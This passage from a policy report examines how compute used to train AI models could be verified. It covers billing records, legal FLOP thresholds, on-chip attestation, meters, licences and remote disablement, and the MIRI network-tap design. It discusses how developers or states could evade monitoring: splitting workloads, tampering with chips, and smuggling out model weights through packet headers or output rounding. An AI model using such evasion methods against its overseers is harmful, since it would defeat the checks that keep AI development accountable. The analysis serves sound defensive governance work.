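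Billing records give only a rough figure for compute. Suppose a customer rents 50,000 H100s for 30 days, or 36 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, that is 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about half the threshold in the running example. In 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, the total would be twice as large, just over the threshold. The provider needs technical data about the number format and the actual utilisation to know whether the customer has crossed it.

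Heim and colleagues state that without direct access to a customer's code and data, a provider can't currently verify what kind of data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. They suggest that confidential computing might eventually let customers prove these things.

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist study cases where developers split or alter workloads to avoid regulation. They propose a detection method based on what cloud companies can realistically observe. But if a customer uses several providers, each provider's records may show only modest jobs, so someone has to combine them. A provider in a country without reporting duties may keep no usable records, which is why Heim and colleagues consider adoption by many countries essential.

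Companies such as Google and Meta own their data centres, so for much of their work no separate provider can supply records. Heim and colleagues would extend the same duties to these companies, so that they can't escape the rules by calling their use internal. But the developer would then be keeping the records itself, which makes them no more independent than its own logs.

### Legal thresholds and the rules for counting

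Under the EU's AI Act, a company that provides a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite reaching the threshold. California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above the threshold must publish information about each new model before release. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

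In the United States, Executive Order 14110 began a scheme under which cloud companies would identify foreign customers and report any who trained highly capable models, as Heim and colleagues describe. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A newer American threshold applies to access to chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a Commerce Department rule of 16 November 2026. Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to send chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more compute than about 760 H100s provide. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. Data centres must answer questions about their customers, and the department treats those that don't as potential violators. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips outside China make up about a fifth of the country's AI compute,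 and doubts whether the department will enforce the rule.

Limits on access are simpler to apply than limits on training, because nobody has to decide which work belongs to which model. Whether a training run reached 10^26 FLOP can be determined only after someone has settled what to count. This qualifies the argument in *Beyond the Threshold*, a forum post that supports compute limits, that their great strength is measurability because a run of that size either happened or it didn't.

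In reinforcement learning, whether discarded attempts count toward the total can determine whether a developer must declare a model. For example, suppose pre-training a dense model with one trillion parameters took 7 × 10^25 FLOP. During reinforcement learning, the model generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts, which takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer trains it on a quarter of them, which takes another 1.5 × 10^25. The developer must declare the model if every attempt counts, because the total is 1.05 × 10^26, but not if discarded attempts are excluded, which lowers the total to 9 × 10^25.

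Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for writing accounting rules. They want rules that regulators can apply in practice, that leave little room for gaming and that don't discourage developers from managing risks. The last aim can conflict with the other two. Counting safety tests towards the threshold would give a developer just below it a reason to test less, but exempting them would give the developer a reason to describe other work as testing. Casper and colleagues also want standards that can change with the technology and that companies in different countries can apply consistently.

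Similar choices arise when work is spread over several jobs or sites. A developer may pre-train a model in one data centre and continue from the saved checkpoint in another a month later. If the law counts each job separately, two jobs of 6 × 10^25 FLOP both fall below the threshold of 10^26. If it counts everything that went into the final weights, the total is 1.2 × 10^26. The second rule is harder to avoid, but the verifier has to trace the model's history, which requires links between log entries or records of the checkpoints.

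### What a correct total says about a model

Even a perfectly accurate total is only a proxy for what a model can do.

One reason is that training methods improve. If developers need g times less compute each year to reach the same performance, then:

compute needed after t years = original compute ÷ g^t

Suppose a model needs 10^26 FLOP today. In two years, developers could match it with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP if g is 2, 1.1 × 10^25 if g is 3 (barely above the EU threshold), or 10^24 if g is 10 (well below it). A fixed threshold could therefore become ten times too high in one year if g is 10, or in more than three years if g is 2.

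The rate is hard to estimate because it depends on how one measures performance. OpenAI recently published figures for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers and setting safety standards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the release, notes that the figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. It attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training. An estimate of efficiency based on prediction alone would have missed most of that progress.

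From GPT-5.3 onwards, the perplexity figures improve again. An employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, said in a personal capacity that perplexity is a better guide than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to account for much of the recent acceleration. But perplexity scores are hard to compare across developers, because they divide text into tokens differently and use different data. OpenAI also acknowledges that it tested on a small amount of text.

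Limits that apply only to large training runs are weaker because research can continue while those runs are stopped. Amodei expects smaller experiments at Anthropic to make up for part of its delay, but by no means all of it. Lifland warns of a "software overhang". If developers keep finding better methods but can't yet use them in a large run, the next approved run may produce a sudden jump in capability. He therefore wants limits on research compute as well as on training runs.

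Distillation also weakens the link between compute and capability. A developer who trains a new model on a stronger model's answers gains some of its abilities without repeating the work that produced them. The new model's compute total normally leaves out the compute used to train the stronger one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them so closely. That estimate covers published ideas, stolen secrets and shared training tasks as well as distillation.

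The contribution is even harder to isolate for a single model. After American officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling American models to make its Kimi K3, Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls* noted that nobody outside the company knew how much of the model's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ingenuity. A verifier who knew exactly how many chip-hours Moonshot had used would face the same uncertainty.

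A compute account can record where training data came from. Dean and Larsen's logs mark inference whose output is used in training. The AI Futures Project would also have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' traffic. Otherwise, a company could have another firm generate its training data, and the compute would appear only in that firm's accounts.

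Developers can also improve a model's answers after training ends by having it generate a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. A model with one trillion parameters uses about 2 × 10^15 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and 2 × 10^17 to write 100,000. On a hard maths problem, the longer attempt may succeed where the shorter one fails, even though the weights and total training compute are the same. To find out what the model can do, a regulator has to test it with a generous token allowance.

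### Why thresholds may still be useful as a first filter

Critics have concluded that regulators should look at risk rather than compute. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised this issue in 2024 about an earlier bill, but a year later he signed SB 53, which has a compute threshold.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) defends using compute thresholds to decide which models to examine, but rejects using them to decide which models are safe. It focuses on abilities that no model has yet but that one may soon develop, such as substantially helping an amateur make a biological weapon. At the time, the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers seemed likely to appear first in the largest models. A regulator could set the threshold just above the current generation, test every model that crosses it,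 and raise it if the tests find nothing alarming. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) adds that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities not yet observed in existing ones, which is a reason to examine new models even when nobody suspects a particular danger.

Transformer argues that the alternative, testing every model for every serious risk, would burden small companies while adding little safety. A developer can estimate its compute before training starts, but it needs a model before it can test abilities. Transformer accepts that compute is a poor guide to other harms, including racial bias and fake sexual images, which small models can cause just as easily.

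The growth of reinforcement learning and distillation since 2024 has weakened the argument for compute thresholds but not refuted it. Large developers still have the most compute and are likely to produce the strongest models, so a threshold should catch most of the models that reach a dangerous ability first. It is less suited to catching later models that imitate them. If ChinaTalk's estimate of the gap is right and some of the later models take much less compute to train, a regulator that finds a dangerous ability in a new model may have only six or seven months before a similar model appears below the threshold.

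## Monitoring and limits built into AI chips

A developer's own logs are weak evidence against that developer. An AI chip could instead record its own work and sign the record with a secret key that the chip's owner can't read. The chip could also enforce limits, for example by slowing down when its licence runs out. O'Gara and colleagues call both functions hardware-enabled mechanisms. Some need only new firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a chip), others need a new chip, and nearly all depend on attestation.

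### How a chip proves what it is running

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains attestation for people who work on AI policy. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a secure enclave.) The process has five steps:

1. The manufacturer fuses a unique secret key into each chip. This key vouches for another key that signs reports, and a chain of certificates links both to the manufacturer.
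2. When the chip powers on, it runs a small program from memory that nobody can rewrite. Under secure boot, this program checks the signature on the firmware and starts it only if an approved party signed it. The firmware checks the next program in the same way, and so on up to the operating system.
3. Before each program starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of it and adds the fingerprint to a running measurement.
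4. The verifier sends a random number. The chip puts this number, the measurement and its firmware version into a report and signs it.
5. The verifier checks the certificates, the signature and the random number, then compares the measurement with a list of approved values. It also rejects firmware versions with known faults.

The measurement in step 3 works like this:

new measurement = fingerprint of (old measurement + fingerprint of the next program)

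Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so a program that starts later can't erase the trace of one that started before it. Secure boot keeps unapproved software from starting, and the measurement lets someone outside the building learn which software started.

An AI server contains a main processor and several AI chips, and each of them needs its own report. With Nvidia's H100, a secure enclave in the main processor checks the AI chip's report, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The server can then combine the reports into one for the verifier.

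Compiling the approved list also takes work, because a fingerprint doesn't reveal what a program does. A verifier with the source code can build the program and check whether the fingerprints match. Gloria Z notes that this check often fails for innocent reasons, because ordinary build tools leave small differences between copies. Baker and colleagues suggest that when the verifier doesn't trust the chip's designer to supply the approved fingerprints, both sides simulate a correct start-up together inside a secure enclave and record the result.

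Nvidia already supplies much of this chain. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* reports that each Nvidia data-centre GPU leaves the factory with a digital certificate, which the Fleet Intelligence software uses to sign readings such as power use, temperature and network delay. The software can't attest the older Hopper chips.

### What a valid report leaves open

A valid attestation report identifies the code but not its purpose. An approved training program can train a dangerous model as well as a harmless one. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, summarizes this limit as "attestation delivers facts, not semantics". A chip can show that a certain model used a certain amount of compute, but somebody still has to read the code and test the model to find out whether it is harmful.

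The measurement may also leave out settings that affect how a program behaves, in which case two very different systems can produce the same approved value. Gloria Z reports that the security company Trail of Bits stressed this weakness in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service. Software can also change after it starts. Baker and colleagues suggest a counter that rises whenever the chip runs without approved firmware, or checks at random times that require a quick reply.

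A report usually covers one virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares hardware with others), and another virtual machine on the same hardware could be running something else. Gloria Z considers a site with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 FLOP per second, where 1% of the compute goes unreported. At full speed, that 1% would perform 10^24 FLOP in about 100 days. Valid reports from every declared job therefore don't show that all the computation was reported, even at a known site.

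The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer. Whoever can certify keys can create valid reports for chips that don't exist, and Gloria Z calls this the hardest part of the scheme to accept. It would be an immediate problem for an agreement between the United States and China, since AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American. Open chip designs would help if the verifier could confirm that the factory followed them. Baker and colleagues describe a test for this, in which a laboratory takes a random sample of chips, removes their layers one at a time, photographs each layer with an electron microscope and compares the images with the design. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, and the test destroys each chip it examines.

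Finally, the owner physically possesses the chip. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of secure enclaves and secure boot, sometimes on small budgets, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024, according to Baker and colleagues.

How much protection AI chips need against tampering depends on who might tamper with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that protection need not be perfect. For companies and criminal groups, it only has to make cheating cost more than complying. A state with a specialised laboratory could alter single chips, but probably not thousands of them, and inspectors could look for traces of the attempt. The paper therefore recommends hardware that is tamper-evident (an inspector can tell that someone has interfered) rather than tamper-proof. It treats the risk of a state planting a flaw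 in a whole production run as more serious.

That argument holds for attacks that someone has to repeat on every chip, but not for design flaws, which all chips of the same model share. Baker and colleagues point out that manufacturers usually can't repair flaws in finished hardware. Replacing the million chips in the running example would cost $30 billion at the price they use, $30,000 per H100.

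### Operation meters

The simplest function to add to attestation is a meter. The chip counts some measure of its work and signs the total with its secret key. O'Gara and colleagues list things it could count, including arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, traffic between chips, energy and clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work). Clock cycles are easy to count and hard to falsify, but they give only an upper limit on the number of operations.

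Suppose the developer in the running example declares a run on 25,000 H100s for 40 days, or 24 million chip-hours. Even at peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the run could not have exceeded 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so a verifier could use a meter that records only time to confirm that it stayed below the 10^26 threshold. In 8-bit arithmetic, the upper limit is 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, so the verifier would need a count of operations to tell whether the run stayed below the threshold.

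The H100 has counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic and power. Engineers built them to find faults and improve speed, and firmware can access them, so their readings are weak evidence when the chip's owner is uncooperative. Very detailed counters can also leak information about the data the chip is processing, which is a reason to report totals rather than every reading.

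*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares adapting these counters with two more secure designs. One, by the researcher James Petrie, spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. The paper expresses doubt that such small blocks leave room for the defences that bank cards and payment terminals need. The other design puts the meter in one separate, well-protected processor, which is easier to defend but creates a single point of failure.

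Repurposed counters could therefore soon be used with cooperative companies under domestic law. For the secure designs, the taxonomy cites a 2024 estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If a firm started in January 2027, that point would come between mid-2032 and early 2035.

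### Workload certificates

A workload certificate is a signed statement about one job. It might list the chips involved, the start and end times, fingerprints of the code and the model, the type of job and the meter total. Baker and colleagues outline how a cluster could produce one, assuming that secure boot keeps the right system software running.

The developer first declares whether the job is training or inference, and where in memory the weights and data will be. The system software then checks the declaration against what the chips do. During training, for example, chips regularly combine their results and share the total so that every copy of the model receives the same adjustment. If a job declared as inference shows this pattern, the software shouldn't certify it. If the developer wants to keep the data secret and the verifier wants to do the same with its checks, the comparison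 can run in a secure enclave that releases only a few bits of output.

For a FLOP limit, the software adds up the meter readings from every chip in the job. It needs a reliable list of those chips, because the total would omit any chip not on the list. Baker and colleagues propose that each chip confirm that its neighbours are running the same approved software. If a job continues from an earlier checkpoint, its certificate can include that checkpoint's fingerprint, so that a verifier can add the jobs' totals together.

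A developer might also hand over only the certificates that suit it. To prevent this, each chip could securely store a count of the certificates it has issued. If a chip reports a count of 412 and the verifier has received 411, one is missing. The verifier can also compare the chip-hours on the certificates with the fleet's total, as in the accounts described in the previous section.

Developers have published a limited version that links a model to its code and data. It is harder for system software to identify the real weights and training data when an owner has disguised them, and Baker and colleagues list this among the main unsolved problems. Until someone solves it, a certificate that classifies a workload as inference will be much less reliable than one that records the use of 25,000 chips for 40 days.

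Certificates for large jobs also require protection across many chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* states that confidential computing on GPUs doesn't yet support this, but its source is a 2024 report that predicted Nvidia would add support in the next generation. That generation, Blackwell, has expanded security and attestation functions, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025). The statement may be out of date for newer chips, though it would still apply to much of the hardware in use.

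### Limits on how many chips may be linked

Large training runs depend on fast links between chips, so limiting those links limits the size of a run. O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs. With a fixed set, the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod, and they communicate at full speed within it but slowly with anything outside. With an adjustable cap, each chip checks the identity of any chip that requests a connection and accepts only up to a set number, which a regulator can change. Chips in large clusters fail regularly, and a fixed set makes them difficult to replace, so the adjustable cap is better suited to repairs.

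One proposal would keep traffic outside the pod below 1 GB per second. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 2,000 GB. Sending them at 1 GB per second would take 33 minutes, compared with about two seconds at 1,000 GB per second, roughly the speed of direct connections between AI chips. Chips normally exchange similar data at every training step, so the cap would make a run across several pods impractically slow.

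No chip on the market has a limit of this kind, but part of the necessary hardware exists. The H100 can encrypt its traffic with the main processor. If chips also encrypted their traffic with each other, a regulator could limit the size of a cluster by controlling who receives the keys. O'Gara and colleagues think chip designers may add this encryption anyway, because it also protects model weights from theft.

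Progress in training methods is a bigger problem for cluster limits than the hardware is. Start-ups have pre-trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. Those models are far smaller than frontier ones, and nobody knows whether the methods will keep up with frontier training. Even so, proof that a chip is in a small pod doesn't show that the pod is working alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published analysis of what bandwidth limit would stop frontier training without harming scientific computing.

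### Time-limited licences

A licensed chip works at full speed only while it has a valid licence. O'Gara and colleagues divide the mechanism into a licence, a meter and a throttle. The licence is a short signed message that names one chip and grants it an amount of work. The chip checks the signature with the licensing authority's public key, which it holds in memory that nobody can alter. It also checks that the licence contains the chip's identity number and is newer than the last one it accepted, so an owner can't copy a licence to other chips or use it twice. The meter counts down this amount as the chip works, and when it reaches zero the throttle slows or stops the chip.

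None of this requires a live connection. *Resourced Authority* separates a slow process, in which an authority signs licences, from a fast one, in which the chip counts usage and enforces the limit. It requires that no answer to a user wait for the authority, and that the limit be in units a chip can count, such as operations or running time.

The length of a chip's licence limits how much computing a thief can do with it. Suppose thieves take 10,000 H100s from the hypothetical developer just after renewal. Two-week licences would leave them 3.4 million chip-hours, about 5% of what a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs, while one-year licences would leave them 88 million, more than enough. But two-week licences for a million chips require 26 million renewals a year, and a fault at the authority could halt the developer's business within days.

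How much the throttle slows a chip also matters. One published design would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed. A million chips throttled this way could still do as much arithmetic as 10,000 unrestricted ones, enough to complete a training run at the threshold in 289 days.

Intel has already sold processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence, under the name Intel On Demand. No AI chip has a licence designed to stop its owner from bypassing it. Representative Bill Foster plans to introduce a bill in early 2027 that would require chips to have a valid licence to run, according to ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* (2026). His reason is that location checks reveal smuggling only after it has happened.

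### Remote disablement

An authority that issues licences can disable a chip by refusing to renew them. This doesn't require sending the chip a signal, so the owner can't prevent it by disconnecting the chip from the internet. Other versions would stop a chip that can't confirm its location, or destroy it when sensors detect tampering. Petrie's design has thousands of security blocks, each of which controls an essential part of the chip's circuitry and needs its own authorisation, so defeating a few blocks would not unlock the whole chip.

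Chip licences that expire would let an authority revise an export decision after the sale. They would also partly address hidden clusters, which meters and certificates can't do. A chip's licence would run out even if a verifier didn't know where the chip was and so couldn't collect its records. Baker and colleagues caution that this works only after someone has found the factories that make the chips, and perhaps also the older clusters, whose chips wouldn't have expiring licences.

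Sharma (2026), in the newspaper column *'Kill switch'*, finds no widely documented case of a chip company acknowledging that it had remotely disabled commercial chips over an export violation. Manufacturers would have to build this function in deliberately, and Sharma notes that chips on the general market usually lack it. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, reports that the software can't switch off a GPU.

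### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

All the functions so far enforce or record something the designer chose in advance. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would let the parties change the rules after the chips are in use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, called the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside, where it reads all the data and instructions that pass, keeps signed records, and can block activity that breaks the current rules. The rules might at first require only a count of operations, then require a licence for large runs after a new agreement.

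If sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure, the hardware wipes its secrets, including the key that signs its records. It can also blow many tiny fuses to ruin the AI chip. Wiping the key is enough to stop an intruder from producing believable records.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) keeps the processor and the enclosure independent so that different parties could make them. For example, two rival states might each build one of the two and trust the part they built. The processor needs a reliable clock for time-based rules and a secure source of random numbers for cryptography. It could be a separate small chip inside the package of a future AI processor, or part of another chip in that package.

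Engineers have open-source security designs to start from, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, but several problems remain:

- **Speed.** The guarantee processor has to handle all the data entering and leaving the AI chip, and no published work has measured how much this would slow the chip down.
- **Heat.** Existing tamper-proof enclosures protect small devices, while an AI chip gives off hundreds of watts that the enclosure must let out without leaving an opening.
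- **False alarms.** If each enclosure raised one false alarm per century, a fleet of a million would have 27 a day. If every alarm destroyed a chip, the developer would lose almost 10,000 chips a year.

The proposal's originators were confident in 2024 that some version was feasible, but expected early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. They thought high physical security could take several years to achieve. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats FlexHEG as one of a range of mechanisms, with simpler ones based on existing secure enclaves available earlier. It acknowledges that full control built into the chip is not yet available for most hardware.

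### Testing the April 2026 taxonomy

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working systems or prototypes, and "near-term" ones need only further engineering. Those rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no prototype, and nobody has a clear way to build the "speculative" ones. The ratings are based on a review of published work, without new experiments, and follow the more cautious view where sources disagree. The table compares the ratings with the papers from 2025.

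| Function | Rating in April 2026 | Comparison with the 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Near-term with commercial hardware; requires R&D to resist states | Baker and colleagues also doubt that current chips, or the next generation, are robust |
| Operation meters | Requires R&D | O'Gara and colleagues note that chips track many of the quantities already, but not securely |
| Workload certificates | Requires R&D | Baker and colleagues agree, and give a detailed outline |
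| Limits on linked chips | Speculative in the chip; near-term in outside equipment | O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to build them |
| Licences | Requires R&D | O'Gara and colleagues call the research nascent but cite Intel's product |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D; speculative politically | Baker and colleagues see serious trade-offs in adding enforcement |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* is still comparing basic designs |

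The classification mostly holds up, with two exceptions. Attestation on commercial hardware now looks deployable, because Nvidia plans to require it from neoclouds outside the United States. Limits on linked chips seem closer to "requires R&D" than "speculative", since O'Gara and colleagues give a plausible route and part of the encryption hardware exists, but these limits may no longer be useful by the time they are ready.

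A single rating also hides how much the protection a chip needs depends on its owner. A licence for a cooperative company needs little beyond what Intel has already sold, while the same licence for a hostile state needs protection that no AI chip has. The taxonomy does split some ratings by owner, and the changes above don't alter its main finding that the functions a treaty would need most are the least mature. The taxonomy adds that a few companies can be made to adopt new hardware only while they dominate chipmaking, and that their dominance may end before the hardware is ready.

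### The dispute over backdoors and off-switches

In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over concerns that the H20, a chip the United States had recently cleared for export to China, might contain tracking and positioning functions. Nvidia replied in English and Chinese that its chips had "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware", as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports. The company was also addressing Washington, where Congress was considering the Chip Security Act.

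Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued that any single built-in point of control is a weakness that hackers and hostile states will eventually find. He compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He cited the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s to encrypt voice calls while leaving the government a way to listen. Objections to the surveillance and weaknesses in the technology kept it from wide use.

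Nvidia also had commercial reasons for this position. It said the halt in H20 sales had cut about $8 billion from its revenue forecast. By December 2025 it was developing its own location software, which became Fleet Intelligence.

O'Gara and colleagues, who support hardware-enabled mechanisms, treat the Clipper chip as a warning and would monitor only high-end data-centre chips, not gaming hardware. They also think reliable monitoring could benefit companies, because a government that can see how chips are used has less reason to ban their sale to third countries.

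One reply to Nvidia is that reporting differs from control. Sharma's column blurs the two by describing telemetry (a chip's readings about its own condition) as something that can kill a chip, though it later says that telemetry alone shuts nothing down. A thief who stole the key to a signed meter could falsify records, while one who stole the key to a licensing system could release every chip from its limits. An attacker could also stop every chip by keeping the licensing authority from signing. Reber's argument is therefore much stronger against off-switches than against meters.

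To address the fear of hidden functions, FlexHEG's designers would ideally give the guarantee processor a public, standard design that every party could inspect. The parties would still have to decide who holds the key for signing licences. *Resourced Authority* observes that whoever controls this key is the real governing authority, regardless of the law, and suggests dividing it so that several parties must act together. Other proposals would require approval from a majority of a group of governments, or from all of them. Nobody has built such a system or decided what happens when one government fails to respond.

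Baker and colleagues propose a compromise in which a small, known group of the developer's own chips would approve licences and the verifier would monitor all communication with that group. The verifier would learn of every licence but could not refuse one. This would suit states that might accept inspection but not a foreign power's ability to switch off their data centres. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly inspects nuclear sites but has no power to shut them down remotely.

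China's concern about the H20 went beyond shutdown, however, because even a chip that only reports its location and activity sends that information to someone. Fleet Intelligence sends it to Nvidia, an American company subject to American law. Open-source software lets a customer check what data is sent but not what happens to it afterwards, so a rival state would probably insist on a recipient that both sides had agreed on.

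## Monitoring devices added to a data centre

Two rival states are unlikely to trust each other's chips, and proving that a chip has no hidden functions is extremely hard. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with very simple circuits, according to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. This 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes leaving the AI chips as they are and attaching simple monitoring devices to the cables around them. Each side would need to trust only the electronics it supplied and a few non-electronic parts, such as glass fibres, that anyone can inspect.

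Cankaya wants a system that can be installed in weeks or months, whereas new AI chips take years to arrive. The design collects evidence about every workload because total training compute wouldn't show, for example, that a developer had used an approved model for a banned purpose. The rule in the running example covers only the size of training runs, so it needs less detail, but the verifier still has to know that no run is missing from the records.

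### From a customer's request to a random check

Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot. The design handles it in six steps:

1. The question enters a monitored group of servers through a cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A network tap copies everything that passes, including file transfers and other customers' traffic.
2. The tap divides the copy into groups of packets (the small units in which networks send data) and computes a fingerprint of each group. It doesn't interpret the contents.
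3. The fingerprints leave through an optical fibre that splits in two, with one branch going to the verifier and the other to the developer. Both sides store the fingerprints and note when they arrived.
4. The developer computes the same fingerprints from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
5. The developer keeps the readable traffic and writes a manifest, which lists the request or job that each fingerprint belongs to.
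6. Later, the verifier picks fingerprints at random and demands the traffic behind them. The developer feeds it into a sealed evaluation environment in its own data centre, which reruns the work and releases only an agreed result.

The fingerprints are commitments, so the developer can't rewrite the traffic once the verifier has chosen what to check. If the developer can't supply data that match a fingerprint, it fails the check. If the data match but the rerun gives a different result, either the manifest is false or something has malfunctioned.

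A fingerprint normally reveals nothing about the traffic it was computed from, but a verifier could identify a very short message by fingerprinting every likely message and looking for a match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that one specialised chip could do this within a month for a meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens. Each fingerprint should therefore cover a longer stretch of traffic.

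Capture and evaluation are separate because they need different equipment. The tap has to keep up with the network continuously while handling the developer's secrets, so it should be as simple as possible. An earlier research note, Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, suggests making its logic simple enough for inspectors to examine physically. Evaluation needs powerful, programmable computers, which are harder to secure, but they only have to process a small sample and can work slowly. The verifier can also re-examine old traffic with better software, so a developer trying to disguise a workload has to anticipate methods that don't exist yet.

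The size of the monitored group depends on the workload. A group of a few hundred chips is enough for inference, because the heaviest traffic stays inside it. Large training runs need either a boundary around the whole cluster or taps on the much faster cables inside it. Those internal taps would probably have to record random samples of the traffic. A tap at the boundary makes it harder to get the results of secret training out without leaving a record, but it doesn't stop the training itself.

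### Why several devices compute the same fingerprint

The developer's device and the verifier's device both compute the fingerprints, because a developer computing them alone could invent them, and a verifier computing them alone could send out stolen secrets that looked like fingerprints. Every correctly working device produces the same fingerprint from the same data, so a hidden message would change the value and the two fingerprints would not match. Cankaya would ideally build each tap from several minimal devices from different suppliers, so that an attacker would have to corrupt all of them in the same way at the same time.

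A malicious device could still hide information in the timing or brightness of its light signals. To prevent this, the developer's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back, then sends it on at times the verifier's device can't control. A second splitter returns a copy to the verifier's device, which checks that the developer hasn't changed the fingerprints. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which inspectors can check with a microscope.

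The developer could also hide information in traffic leaving the data centre. Packets have header fields that the sender can fill in freely, and a single field can carry about 15 bits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* therefore proposes an "active warden", a device that overwrites these fields with random numbers and forwards the packets on a fixed schedule. Each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the warden combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.

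The largest remaining leak is in the model's own answers. Rounding can make reruns on different hardware differ slightly, and a verifier who tolerates these differences leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. For 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens per second each, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is serving customers and that the developer controls all the outputs. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* bases its whole design on this capacity for hidden data, which shrinks as a permitted computation predicts each output better.

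### Guards and inspections

Fingerprints cover only the traffic on tapped cables. A developer could add another cable, hide a radio transmitter or replace a tap with a copy, and even perfect fingerprints would not reveal it. Cankaya assumes that in the near future, seals and other signs of tampering won't be enough against a state, so the design needs guards, cameras and inspectors.

They would continuously monitor the outer perimeter, the tap cabling, who enters the building and which devices those people touch. Sensors would check for suspicious radio or sound signals and could send the verifier only an alarm. Inspectors would also examine random samples of the splitters and sensors and confirm who made each device. Since inspectors might be spies, the developer could require them to work in teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

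Radio signals and power lines are the unmonitored routes that could carry the most data. Cankaya considers it realistic to reduce such leaks to below a few kilobits per second, but not to zero. At one kilobit per second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but sending out a 1,000-token answer would take under 20 seconds. This limit therefore protects much better against secretly exporting a model than against secretly using one.

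### What exists and what it might cost

Nobody has built the complete system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* describes its device as conceptual and reports only a software simulation, which processed about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. Some of the system's parts are further along. Researchers at Rice University built an active warden from a programmable network switch, and others have run such devices at full speed on 100-gigabit links. The German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its network traffic. But no one has made a warden with its logic fixed in the circuit, which Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need, or tested the cross-checking against skilled attackers.

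Cankaya aims to keep the system's total cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. These targets are based on a judgement about what governments and companies would accept, not an estimate of what the system would cost. For the developer with a million chips at $30,000 each, the limits are $3 billion and $300 million.

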